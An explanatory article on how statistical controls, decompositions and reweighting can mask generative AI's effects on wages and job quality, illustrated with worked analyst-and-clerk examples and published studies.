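# Which Statistical Controls Hide AI's Effects on Pay and Job Quality

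## What is a control, and how can it hide an effect of AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have since tried to work out how it affects pay and job quality. They can't randomly assign AI to half of an economy, so they mostly compare workers who have a lot to do with AI to workers who have little, and try to make the two groups alike in other respects. A control is a variable that researchers hold fixed for that purpose, such as age, education, occupation, weekly hours or employer. For example, holding occupation fixed means comparing nurses with nurses and bookkeepers with bookkeepers.

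Such comparisons are often necessary, but they can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A bookkeeper may lose income to AI because bookkeeping comes to pay less, or because they lose the job and end up in a call centre that always paid less. Comparing bookkeepers with bookkeepers can detect the first loss but misses the second, because the person in the call centre is no longer among the bookkeepers. Economists use the term "sorting" for the movement of workers into different occupations, firms, hours or non-employment. The harm at issue is a move into a worse job, meaning one with lower earnings or weaker conditions than the worker would have had without AI.

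There is some evidence that sorting matters in practice. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records on millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide job loss. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The adjustment came through employment rather than base pay. They describe this pattern without claiming that AI caused it. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025, revised November 2026) also found fewer workers under 30 in the occupations where AI had advanced most, while college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions in those occupations. If AI is behind these shifts, some people are moving into better jobs while others are shut out, and a study that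 looks only at pay within each occupation would miss much of both.

### Why researchers hold variables fixed

Researchers usually control for variables with regression, which fits an equation to estimate how pay differs with AI among people who have the same values of the other variables in it. Matching pairs each worker in one group with a similar worker in the other. Restricting the sample is also a control. A study of full-time workers holds full-time status fixed even if hours don't appear in any equation. Many studies use fixed effects, which are separate intercepts for each firm, industry, occupation or period, and which limit the comparison to within that unit. They often combine these with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. A decomposition also holds characteristics fixed, and splits a pay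 gap into a part that measured characteristics explain and an unexplained part.

Researchers use controls to deal with confounders, which are variables that influence both contact with AI and the outcome, and so bias the estimate if left out. The best-known labour-market example comes from an earlier technology. In the 1980s and 1990s, workers who used computers earned noticeably more than workers who did not, which could suggest that computers made them more productive. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1996) found a similar premium in German data, but the same techniques also showed large premiums for using calculators, telephones, pens and pencils, and even for sitting down at work. Since pencils are very unlikely to raise wages that much, a more plausible explanation is that the kind of person who holds a desk job earns more and also gets a pencil, a chair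 and a computer.

Comparing pay without controlling for occupation can produce a false effect of AI. Suppose analysts earn $40 an hour on average and clerks earn $25. One group of 100 workers has 60 analysts and 40 clerks. A second group, the only one AI reaches, has 40 analysts and 60 clerks. Suppose also that AI has no effect on anyone's pay or job. Mean pay is $34 an hour in the first group and $31 in the second, so a simple comparison would make AI appear to lower pay by $3 an hour. This error equals the pay premium for analysts ($15) times the difference in the share of analysts (−0.20). Holding occupation fixed gives the correct estimate of zero. In general, the estimate without the control equals the estimate with it plus the effect of the omitted variable times the association between that variable and AI, which is the formula for omitted variable bias.

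### Mediators, colliders, and what "the effect" means

A mediator is a variable that AI changes and that in turn changes the outcome. In the standard example, a college degree helps people get white-collar jobs, which pay more, so occupation carries part of the degree's effect on earnings. Angrist and Pischke (2009), in *Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of their econometrics textbook, show how the estimated effect of schooling changes as they add controls, using a survey of 2,434 American men. With no controls, each extra year of schooling went with about 13% higher wages (a coefficient of 0.132). Adding age, parents' schooling, race and region lowered the coefficient to 0.114, and adding a score on a military aptitude test lowered it to 0.087. Family background and ability plausibly influence both schooling and wages, so these controls seem to remove confounding. Adding occupation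 lowered the coefficient again, to 0.066, but Angrist and Pischke don't treat this last drop as an improvement, because schooling itself helps determine occupation.

Whether to control for occupation depends partly on the question. The total effect of AI is the difference it makes to an outcome through every channel. The direct effect is the part that remains when a stated mediator is held fixed, such as the change in a worker's pay if their occupation had stayed the same. A union negotiating the wage scale for one occupation may care mostly about the direct effect. Anyone asking whether AI has made workers poorer or incomes less equal needs the total effect, because a worker who dropped from a job paying $34 an hour to one paying $25 has lost $9, regardless of how the pay scale changed in either job.

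A collider is a variable that two others influence, and holding it fixed creates a false link between them. Frake, Hagemann and Uribe, in *Collider Bias in Strategy and Management Research*, give an example from the pay of senior executives. Published work had suggested that women executives earn less when their company has a woman as chief executive. Researchers had left chief executives out of the sample because promotion to the top job raises pay. But when a firm promotes a well-paid woman from within, she drops out of the sample just as the firm acquires a woman chief executive. The average pay of the women left in the sample is then lower, although nobody's pay has fallen. Staying in the sample is a collider because it depends both on who becomes chief executive and on how senior, and hence how well paid, an executive already was. As a check, Frake and colleagues ran the same analysis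 on first names, and having a chief executive named John appeared to lower the pay of other executives named John. After they accounted for the bias, they found no evidence that women chief executives harm other women's careers.

A researcher who ignores a confounder or holds a collider fixed gets a biased estimate, and one who holds a mediator fixed removes part of the total effect. The data don't show which of the three a variable is. Occupation was a confounder in the example of the two unequal groups and a mediator in the college example, but the correlations between occupation and pay would look much the same in both.

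### Exposure and adoption

"Contact with AI" can mean exposure or adoption, which have different confounders. AI exposure is the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, which researchers score from task descriptions or usage data. AI adoption is a worker's or firm's actual use of AI. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes what workers could be doing with AI from what they are doing.

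Exposure to AI and actual use of it differ widely. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Only 12% used generative AI for their job, ranging from under 3% to about 25% across countries. Exposure strongly predicted use, and did so more strongly among workers with a degree, more abstract work, or more say in decisions at their workplace. In the United States, *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure scores account for some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption across occupations and tasks. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI.

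Workers who adopt AI, by their own choice or their employer's, tend to be better placed to begin with. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that Danish workers who took up ChatGPT already earned slightly more than their colleagues before its release. A simple comparison of users with non-users would attribute that existing pay gap to AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not has a similar problem, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, because the decision to adopt is related to how a firm is doing.

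Exposure avoids some of this problem because it reflects what the technology can do, which AI developers determine, and not the choices of the workers whose pay is under study. Dominski and colleagues give this as a reason for using it. But exposure does not separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that affected the same occupations at the same time. The technology sector began to contract in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, after a hiring boom and during the sharpest rise in interest rates in decades. Remote work had also spread unevenly across occupations. Each of these could reduce hiring in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect, so a study that ignores them may wrongly attribute the decline to AI.

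Some measures mix exposure with adoption. Scores built from a chatbot's logs partly reflect who uses that chatbot. *Who Uses AI* (2026) warns that the make-up of a platform's users can therefore affect results for any outcome that varies with social status, including wages. It proposes re-weighting the scores to match the workforce and reporting the results with and without re-weighting as the two ends of a range.

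### A worked example: analysts and clerks

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 workers start out identical. Each has 60 analysts and 40 clerks. Of the analysts, 45 earn $42 an hour and 15 earn $34. The clerks all earn $25, so mean pay is $34.00 in both groups. One group is then exposed to AI. Its 15 lower-paid analysts lose their positions and take clerk jobs at $25, and nothing else changes.

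Mean pay in that group falls by $1.35 to $32.65, because 15 of its 100 workers each lose $9. The groups were identical beforehand, so the difference between them afterwards is the total effect of AI, a $1.35 fall in mean pay, and no control is needed to find it.

A researcher might still control for occupation, perhaps out of a reasonable worry that the groups started out different. If the data record workers' current occupations, the regression compares current analysts across the two groups, and does the same for current clerks. The 45 analysts remaining in the group that AI reached average $42, which is $2 more than the $40 average for the 60 analysts in the other group. Clerks earn $25 in both groups. The regression averages the two differences, giving more weight to an occupation the more people it has and the more evenly they split between the groups. Here the weights are about 53%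 for analysts and 47% for clerks, so the estimate is plus $1.05, and the study would report that AI raised pay.

If the researcher controls for the occupation that workers held before AI arrived, the displaced workers are still counted as analysts. The 60 former analysts, including those displaced, now average $37.75, against $40 for the analysts in the other group. Former clerks' average pay is the same in both groups. Weighting the two differences 60 to 40 gives an estimate of minus $1.35 again.

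Controlling for current occupation can also make a gain look like a loss. Suppose AI instead lets 15 clerks move up into analyst jobs at $34, with everything else as before. Mean pay rises by $1.35, but the estimate that controls for current occupation is minus $0.82, because the newcomers lower the analysts' average pay to $38.80.

| What happens | True total effect | No control | Control for current occupation | Control for occupation before AI |
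|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 lower-paid analysts become clerks | −$1.35 | −$1.35 | +$1.05 | −$1.35 |
| 15 clerks become analysts at $34 | +$1.35 | +$1.35 | −$0.82 | +$1.35 |
| AI changes nothing, but the group it reaches began with 40 analysts, not 60 | $0 | −$3.00 | $0 | $0 |

The last row is the earlier case of unequal groups, which is why researchers control for occupation at all. Controlling for occupation before AI gives the right answer in every row, while controlling for current occupation does so only where AI has not moved anyone to a different occupation. Researchers usually cannot know in advance whether it has.

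### Two separate errors

The estimate of plus $1.05 is $2.40 away from the truth, and that distance has two sources.

One problem is that controlling for current occupation removes the part of AI's effect that comes from changing people's occupations. To isolate this problem, suppose all 60 analysts had earned $40. AI again moves 15 of them into clerk jobs, and the group's mean pay falls by $2.25. Current analysts now earn $40 in both groups and clerks earn $25 in both, so a regression that controls for current occupation estimates an effect of zero. The whole loss came from changes in occupation, and the regression compares only people in the same occupation. Sociologists call this overcontrol bias. If it were the only problem, the regression would still give AI's direct effect, since AI did not change what anyone earned within a given job.

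In the original example the direct effect is zero as well, but the regression gives plus $1.05. This second error arises because the control compares groups that AI has made different. The 45 analysts who remain were always the better-paid ones. AI did not raise their pay by a cent. Angrist and Pischke write the comparison as a sum, which in the terms of the example reads:

Pay gap among current analysts = effect of AI on those who are still analysts + (what those people would earn without AI − what analysts in the other group earn)

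The effect on those who are still analysts is zero, and the bracket is $42 minus $40, so the $2 gap is entirely selection. As for the clerks, the group that AI reached now has 55, 15 of whom lost $9 each, an average loss of $2.45 across all 55. Without AI, those 55 people would have averaged $27.45, which is $2.45 more than the $25 that clerks in the other group earn. The loss and the selection cancel, so the comparison shows no difference between clerks.

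Current occupation is both a mediator and a collider. AI affects it, and so do the things that already made some analysts better paid than others, such as skill, experience or a good manager. When a researcher holds occupation fixed, high-paying skills become associated with AI, even though AI did not give anyone those skills.

The second error can go in either direction. If AI had displaced 15 of the $42 analysts, mean pay would have fallen by $2.55, and a regression controlling for current occupation would give minus $0.35, which has the right sign but is only about a seventh of the true loss. Randomisation does not solve the problem, because the estimate is wrong even though the two groups started out identical, as a perfect lottery would have made them. For the same reason, Angrist and Pischke reject the common reading of such an estimate as the part of the effect that occupation does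 not explain. Estimating the true direct effect requires further assumptions about what else affects both occupation and pay.

American wage data may already show something like this example. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) covers 281 cognitive occupations and measures how much of their work is carrying out tasks rather than judging the results. Between 2019 and 2025, occupations with more execution had weaker employment growth but faster growth in mean wages. This could have happened because lower-paid workers left first, because the remaining work became more demanding, or because human execution became scarce, which raised its pay. Mean wages by occupation cannot separate a raise for the same worker from a change in who the workers are, so a rise in an exposed occupation's average pay is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone got a raise.

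### The rule, and where it fails

A bad control is one that biases the estimate of the effect being studied, often because AI has changed the control itself. A practical test for each control variable is whether AI could have changed it. If so, an estimate that holds the variable fixed does not measure AI's total effect. Age and place of birth easily pass this test, and occupation in 2021 also passes, but current occupation, hours and employer do not.

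In the early 1970s, economists began discussing one version of the problem of controlling for something the treatment may have affected, using the example of test scores taken after schooling. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum treated the general problem in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984). Angrist and Pischke popularised the phrase "bad control" among economists, along with the advice to look at timing, since variables fixed before the cause of interest are generally good controls. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) restated the problem using diagrams in which arrows show what causes what. The researcher then checks which paths a control opens or closes. Frake and colleagues cautiously conclude that researchers should use only controls, fixed effects and matching variables from before the treatment.

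For generative AI this means a baseline control, one that dates from before the technology spread, usually before November 2022. Dominski and colleagues, for example, control for the age, gender, race, education and region of each occupation's workforce in the base period. The same test applies to the choice of sample. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covers only full-time workers in firms present throughout the period, so it leaves out anyone whom AI pushed into part-time work or whose firm closed. The researchers acknowledge the restriction on firms. Most people aged 22 to 25 in mid-2026 had not started a career in 2021, so if AI's main effect on them is that nobody hires them, there is no baseline occupation to hold fixed.

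A control can bias an estimate even if it was measured before workers began using AI. Cinelli and colleagues describe two kinds of control that do this. One kind causes M-bias because it is a collider, a variable affected by two others. Suppose some workers took a data course in 2021, either because they liked new technology or because their families could afford the fee. Liking technology later leads people to use AI, and family money leads to higher pay by other routes. If those are the only links, AI use and family money are unrelated in the whole workforce. But among people who took the course, those without family money mostly liked technology, so they are more likely to use AI. Controlling for the course would therefore make AI's effect on pay look lower than it is.

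The other kind is a variable that affects adoption but influences pay only through adoption. One example might be whether an employer already had a contract with a software company that later added an AI assistant to its products. Holding this variable fixed discards the part of adoption that came about by accident and keeps the part that workers chose. Suppose weekly hours of AI use are the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one due to the contract and the other to the worker's own drive. Suppose also that AI has no effect on pay, but each hour of use that comes from drive goes with $2 more in hourly pay because driven people earn more anyway. A regression without the contract variable shows a spurious gain of $1 per hour of use. Holding the contract variable fixed doubles that gain to $2.

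Statisticians have argued over how much this matters. According to Gelman (2009), Donald Rubin and collaborators, including Rosenbaum, held that a model should include all pre-treatment variables, and Judea Pearl objected that some of them create bias. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) cite both kinds of harmful variable against Rosenbaum's view that there is little reason ever to avoid adjusting for something that precedes treatment. For studies of AI and pay, the dispute is mostly a reason not to control for every available baseline variable. But occupation, education and region before 2022 plausibly influence both AI exposure and later earnings directly, so leaving them out would usually be riskier than including them.

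The rule can also be too strict. Controlling for a variable that AI changes but that has no bearing on pay, such as the number of emails a worker receives about AI training, makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The choice is harder when a variable measured after the treatment is the only available stand-in for one that nobody measured before it. Rosenbaum allowed that adjusting for it may then be advisable, provided the researcher checks how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on it. Many surveys put analysts of AI in this position because they record a person's current occupation but not their occupation in 2021.

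Such a survey permits two estimates, one with the control and one without. The true effect sometimes lies between them, but that range may not be much use. In the earlier example, the group began with 40 analysts, 30 earning $42 and 10 earning $34. If AI moves the 10 lower-paid analysts into clerk jobs, the true effect on mean pay is minus $0.90. The estimate without a control is minus $3.90, mostly because of the group's starting mix, and the estimate with a control for current occupation is plus $0.88. The true effect is between the two, but so is zero, so a reader who had only these estimates could not tell whether AI had raised or lowered pay.

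## Is the part of a pay gap that a decomposition explains harmless?

A researcher with one estimate that uses a control and one that doesn't can reconcile them with a decomposition, which splits the pay gap into an explained and an unexplained part. The explained part can include harm from AI, because when AI pushes workers into worse occupations, their losses appear there. In arguments about pay, people often treat the explained part as harmless. They reason, for example, that if women earn less than men partly because fewer of them are surgeons, that part of the gap doesn't come from unfair treatment.

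### The formula

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the decomposition method to Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer who in 1955 wanted to compare death rates between populations with different mixes of age, sex and race. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version for wage gaps, unaware of Kitagawa's paper. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression version.

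With occupation as the only characteristic, and two groups A and B, the formula is:

Mean pay in B − mean pay in A = sum over occupations of (share in B − share in A) × pay in A + sum over occupations of share in B × (pay in B − pay in A)

The first sum, the explained part, is how much A's mean pay would change if A had B's mix of occupations and each occupation still paid what it pays in A. The second sum, the unexplained part, is the average pay difference within occupations, weighted by B's mix.

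When there are many characteristics, the researcher regresses pay on all of them, separately in each group. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, write the result with three terms:

Gap = (intercept in B − intercept in A) + sum of (mean characteristic in B) × (coefficient in B − coefficient in A) + sum of (mean characteristic in B − mean characteristic in A) × (coefficient in A)

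The last term is the explained part, and the first two are the unexplained part. The intercepts absorb any differences between the groups that the researcher did not measure, so the unexplained part can reflect missing variables as well as unequal treatment.

### Analysts and clerks again

In the earlier example, AI pushed the 15 lower-paid of 60 analysts into clerk jobs, and mean pay was $1.35 lower than in the group without AI. Analysts make up 45% of the AI group and 60% of the other. At the no-AI group's wages, an analyst earns $15 more than a clerk, so the explained part of the gap is −0.15 × $15, or −$2.25. The remaining analysts in the AI group earn $2 more on average than analysts in the other group, so the unexplained part is 0.45 × $2, or +$0.90.

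The choice of which group's wages to use is arbitrary, and it changes the size of the explained and unexplained parts. At the AI group's wages, an analyst earns $17 more than a clerk, so the explained part is −$2.55 and the unexplained part is +$1.20. Kitagawa averaged the two groups' wages.

| Wages used to value the change in occupations | Explained | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The no-AI group's | −$2.25 | +$0.90 | −$1.35 |
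| The AI group's | −$2.55 | +$1.20 | −$1.35 |
| Average of the two | −$2.40 | +$1.05 | −$1.35 |

Nobody got a raise, but someone who looks for harm in the unexplained part would conclude from any row that AI raised pay. The loss is in the explained part, which overstates it. The −$2.25 is calculated as if each of the 15 displaced workers lost $15, the difference in pay between an average analyst and a clerk. But these were the lower-paid analysts, who earned $34 and lost $9. The extra $6 for each of them, averaged over all 100 workers, is the $0.90 that shows up as an unexplained gain. If AI had instead moved 15 clerks up into analyst jobs at $34, the signs would flip, with an explained gain of $2.25 and an unexplained loss of $0.90.

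The explained part isn't always harm either. In the earlier variant, where all the analysts earned $40 and AI moved 15 of them into clerk jobs, the −$2.25 gap is entirely explained. Now suppose AI had no effect, and the group it reached had 45 analysts from the start. The gap is again −$2.25 and entirely explained. The two data sets are identical, so a researcher can't tell from any decomposition of current pay and occupation whether AI lowered anyone's pay. That requires knowing which jobs people held before AI.

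The explained and unexplained parts of a pay gap also have opposite signs in some real data. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reports an estimated union pay premium of 7.4% in a long-running US household survey, and 10.8% when the comparison holds the type of job fixed. Unions covered 55% of the blue-collar workers but only 18% of the white-collar workers, who earn more, so the mix of jobs lowered union members' average pay while higher pay within each type of job raised it.

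Dividing the unexplained part among the characteristics raises a further problem, because the result depends on which category the regression leaves out as the point of comparison. If the regression omits clerks, the whole unexplained $0.90 belongs to occupation. If it omits analysts, occupation's contribution becomes −$1.10 and the intercept's becomes +$2.00. Fortin and colleagues argue that this problem has no general solution, since the choice of omitted category is arbitrary unless it has some economic meaning.

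### When losses fall in one part of the distribution

A change in mean pay can hide which workers lose pay. In the example, mean pay fell by 4%, but the median fell from $34 to $25 because the displaced analysts had been in the middle of the pay ranking. The 10th and 90th percentiles did not change.

Reweighting, which DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux introduced to wage decompositions in 1996, covers the whole pay distribution. The researcher weights each worker in one group so that the group's characteristics match those of the other. To give the no-AI group the AI group's mix of occupations, the researcher counts each analyst as 0.75 of a person and each clerk as 1.375, which makes 45 analysts and 55 clerks. Giesecke and Jann note in *Decomposition methods* that the researcher can then calculate any summary of the resulting distribution. The reweighted group's mean pay is $31.75, which again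 gives an explained part of −$2.25. Its median is $25, so the change in occupations accounts for the entire $9 fall in the median, which the mean alone would not have shown.

Reweighting removes the same share of analysts at every pay level, but AI did not. In the group that AI reached, all 45 analysts earning $42 kept their jobs, while the reweighted group contains about 34 people earning that much. Pay at the 60th percentile is $42 with and without AI, yet reweighting produces an explained loss of $8 and an unexplained gain of $8. Reweighting locates losses correctly only if the people who left an occupation were typical of it.

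Reweighting also requires a comparison group that includes people doing the same jobs. Suppose AI moves 15 clerks into a new job checking a chatbot's answers for $15 an hour. The 10th percentile of pay falls by $10, the mean falls by only $1.50, and the median doesn't change. If nobody in the comparison group does that job, no set of weights can reproduce it. Fortin and colleagues give the example of occupations linked to information technology that existed in 2000 but not in 1980.

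Quantile regression estimates how characteristics relate to a chosen percentile of pay, but the usual version uses percentiles among people with the same characteristics, not among all workers. It would describe the lowest-paid analysts, who may not be low-paid compared with workers overall. A researcher also can't average its results to get the percentile for all workers, as one can with means. In the no-AI group, the median analyst earns $42 and the median clerk $25. Their average, weighted by the number of workers in each job, is $35.20, but the median worker in the whole group earns $34.

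Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, proposed a regression for percentiles of the overall pay distribution. It replaces each worker's pay with a measure of how much that worker shifts the percentile, called the recentered influence function. For the 10th percentile, the regression in effect estimates how each characteristic changes the share of all workers who earn less than the current 10th-percentile wage, then converts that change into dollars. If a change in the mix of jobs puts an extra 1% of workers below that wage, and about 4% of workers fall in each one-dollar band of wages around it, the 10th percentile falls by roughly 25 cents.

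The coefficients from such a regression go into the same formula as for the mean, so the researcher can estimate how much occupation, education or region contributed to a change at the bottom of the distribution. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018) combine the two tools. They first reweight to separate the explained part from the unexplained part, then use these regressions to divide each part among the variables. The regressions give only a local approximation, and Fortin and colleagues say its accuracy depends on the application. The approximation probably works better for a gradual drift in the mix of jobs than for an occupation that suddenly loses a quarter of its workers. Both tools help show where in the distribution the losses fall, which matters for inequality. But neither makes the explained part easier to interpret, because neither distinguishes a move that AI caused from a difference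 that was always there.

### Why the order of variables changes their shares

Studies often add controls one at a time and attribute to each the amount by which the pay gap shrinks when they add it. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, shows that these amounts depend on the order of the controls if the controls are correlated with one another.

Suppose that analysts earn $10 an hour more than clerks in the same industry, and that finance pays $6 an hour more than other industries for the same occupation. In one group, 60% of workers are analysts and 60% work in finance. In the other, both shares are 40%. The gap in mean pay is $3.20. Within each group, analysts are 50 percentage points more likely than clerks to work in finance, so occupation and industry partly stand in for each other. If a researcher adds occupation first, the gap falls by $2.60, and adding industry removes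 the remaining $0.60. If the researcher adds industry first, the gap falls by $2.20, and adding occupation removes the remaining $1.00. So occupation explains either 81% or 31% of the gap, depending on the order.

Gelbach estimates the full regression once and multiplies each variable's coefficient by the difference in that variable between the groups, which here gives $2.00 for occupation and $1.20 for industry whatever the order. The regression formula above does the same for the explained part of a gap in means. According to Fortin and colleagues, reweighting one variable after another is sensitive to order, but regressions based on the influence function are not. A study of AI that enters industry before occupation could report that occupational moves hardly matter, when that result mostly reflects the order.

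### The precedent of the gender pay gap

Economists who study pay differences between women and men have argued for decades about what the explained part means. In the United States, women's average hourly wage is about 80% of men's, according to *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2023). An adjusted gap, which compares women and men with similar education, occupation and experience, is usually smaller. Some people take the adjusted gap as the measure of discrimination, but critics object that the adjustment removes the effect of whatever steers women into lower-paid work.

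Huber (2014), in *Causal pitfalls in the decomposition of wage gaps*, formalizes this objection. Gender comes before education and occupation, which in turn affect pay. For the two parts of a decomposition to have a causal meaning, the explained part must be the effect of gender that runs through the measured characteristics, and the unexplained part must be the rest of the effect. That makes the decomposition a mediation model, which Huber considers probably too simplistic. The model assumes that, among people of the same gender, nothing that influences pay also influences education or occupation, but parents' schooling plausibly influences all three. Huber proposes estimators from causal mediation analysis that need weaker assumptions.

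*Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, argues that decomposition, unlike mediation analysis, assumes no causal order. That is a fair defence of decomposition as arithmetic. The −$2.25 in the example is a correct calculation about the mix of jobs, whatever produced that mix. But calling the explained part harmless is a causal claim, and it requires assumptions that the arithmetic does not. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), which reanalyses the gender pay gap in western Germany, notes that decomposition studies often never define the causal quantity they aim to estimate.

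Fortin and colleagues do not think decompositions can generally be interpreted causally, but they show that the unexplained part can be the effect of belonging to a group, such as a union, under a condition called ignorability. This condition allows unmeasured traits to be related to measured ones, as ability is to education, but the relationship must be the same in both groups. The example doesn't meet this condition because AI removed the $34 analysts from one group, so whatever made some analysts worth $42 and others $34 is now distributed differently among the remaining analysts in the two groups.

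The size of the estimates also depends on the assumptions. Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, applied five methods to the same US survey of 6,658 people, who were 35 to 43 when they reported their wages in 2000. The first was the standard Oaxaca-Blinder regression. The second, reweighting, drops the assumption that pay is linear in the characteristics. The third also adjusts for traits fixed at or before birth, such as race, birth order and parents' education. The last two also try to correct for missing wages among people who worked little or not at all, since 87% of the men but only 70% of the women had worked at least 1,000 hours in the previous year. One uses measured characteristics to do this. The other adds the number of young children as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether someone works but, by assumption, not what they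 would earn.

| Method | Total gap (log points) | Explained | Unexplained | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oaxaca-Blinder regression | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.215 | 27.9% |
| Reweighting | 0.293 | 0.109 | 0.184 | 37.1% |
| Reweighting, adjusted for traits at birth | 0.264 | 0.093 | 0.171 | 35.2% |
| The same, corrected for who works, using measured characteristics | 0.365 | 0.092 | 0.273 | 25.3% |
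| The same, with number of children as instrument | 0.137 | −0.014 | 0.151 | −10.3% |

A gap of 0.299 log points means that women's typical hourly wage was about 26% below men's. The last row is of little use because its estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero and Huber and Solovyeva suspect a weak or invalid instrument. In the other four rows, the explained share ranges from a quarter to more than a third. Adjusting for traits at birth changed little, although Huber and Solovyeva warn that their list of traits was short. Correcting for who works raised the total gap by 0.10 log points, almost all of it in the unexplained part.

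The choice of characteristics also mattered. Many studies record only people's current situation. When Huber and Solovyeva dropped the variables describing work and family histories, along with some more flexible terms, the explained share fell from 27.9% to 22.5% in the regression and from 37.1% to 25.9% under reweighting. They advise against using a single decomposition to draw policy conclusions, such as how much discrimination there is.

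### What adjusted gaps are good for

Adjusted gaps have a narrower use, which is to show whether people who do similar work get similar pay. Vafa and colleagues defend them on this ground in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024). A large gap between women and men with the same career histories suggests that remedies should address bargaining or fairness in how employers set wages. If most of the gap comes from differences in careers, they suggest, education and career choices may be the better target. A tribunal hearing an equal-pay claim needs the adjusted comparison, because the raw gap would reveal very little about whether an employer had underpaid a particular woman.

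How much of a pay gap a decomposition explains depends on what the researcher has measured. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 23.7 million résumés to summarise people's full job histories, and found that it could explain about 25% of the gap that a simpler regression left unexplained. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025), which decomposes the pay that women and men ask for, estimated that missing factors would have to be about one-third as strong as occupation to account for the whole unexplained gap. The study treats this as a demanding threshold because occupation is such a powerful predictor, but its data lacked skills, experience and detailed job preferences, which together might well meet it.

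More complete data on careers can enlarge the explained part of a pay gap without making that part any more harmless. Vafa and colleagues followed workers for 12 years, starting when they were aged 25 to 35, and found that the gender pay gap grew by 0.049 log points. Changes in job history explained 0.037 of this growth, mainly because women moved into lower-paid sequences of jobs than men did. The gap narrowed for workers who began the period aged 40 to 50.

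The narrower question is reasonable to ask about AI too, but AI may also change who holds the job. In the analyst example, the true effect on pay within each job is zero, but the decomposition gives +$0.90 or +$1.20. An adjusted gender gap at least compares women and men, whose gender does not depend on which job they have kept. For AI, the comparison needs to follow the same workers over time. Otherwise, a gap between "similar" workers mixes changes in pay with changes in who holds the job.

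### A decomposition of job advertisements

The largest application of these methods to generative AI examines AI exposure in job postings, not pay. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) samples 9,373,092 US job postings from the more than 188 million that the data company Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model extracted the tasks from each posting, and another judged whether generative AI could cut the time for each task by at least half without loss of quality. Each posting's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its tasks that meet this test, with tasks that would need extra software counted as half. The same model scored every year's postings, so a change in the average score should reflect a change in the postings, not in what AI can do.

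Wang and colleagues sorted the postings into cells by occupation, industry and seniority, and used 2021 as the baseline. They split each later change in average exposure into three parts. The composition effect holds each cell's exposure at its 2021 level and lets the mix of postings change. The within-cell effect holds the mix at its 2021 level and lets each cell's exposure change. The interaction effect is the part that arises because both change at once. For the analysts and clerks, this method gives a composition effect of −$2.25, a within-cell effect of +$1.20 and an interaction effect of −$0.30, which is the amount by which the two earlier splits disagreed. The choice of baseline still matters, because starting from the AI group's wages and occupations would give −$2.55, +$0.90 and +$0.30.

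Average exposure fell below its 2021 level from the third quarter of 2023. From then on, the composition effect made up 52% of the movement, the within-cell effect 39.5% and the interaction 8.5%. Among senior jobs, composition made up 71%. Average exposure was 0.404 before ChatGPT arrived and 0.389 after. In a separate Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of that 0.015 drop, changes in measured job characteristics explained 0.010, and occupation made up about 90% of the explained part.

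The largest part of the change was in which jobs employers advertised, and a study that compares only postings of the same occupation, industry and seniority would miss it. Postings moved away from the combinations of these three that are more exposed to AI. Exposure is highest in finance, professional services and information, and lowest in hotels and restaurants, retail and transport. This is compatible with a shift towards worse-paid work, but Wang and colleagues did not decompose pay, so the size of any loss to workers is unknown.

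The percentages are shares of the summed absolute sizes of the three effects, so effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. In the analyst example, the same calculation would give composition 60%, within-cell change 32% and interaction 8%, without showing that the within-cell change raised average pay. This matters less for the overall postings results, because both main effects were negative after mid-2023.

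The within-cell effect is also a weaker measure of change within jobs than its label, "job redesign", suggests. Wang and colleagues compare different advertisements over time rather than following the same job. If firms with highly exposed accounting jobs stop hiring and other firms continue, average exposure among accounting postings falls even though no employer has rewritten a job description. This is the same selection problem as with the analysts who stayed. The seniority categories don't help much, because any posting without clear seniority wording counts as intermediate, and 87% of the sample is in that category. Some of the apparent redesign may therefore be a shift between junior and senior jobs, or between employers, within a cell.

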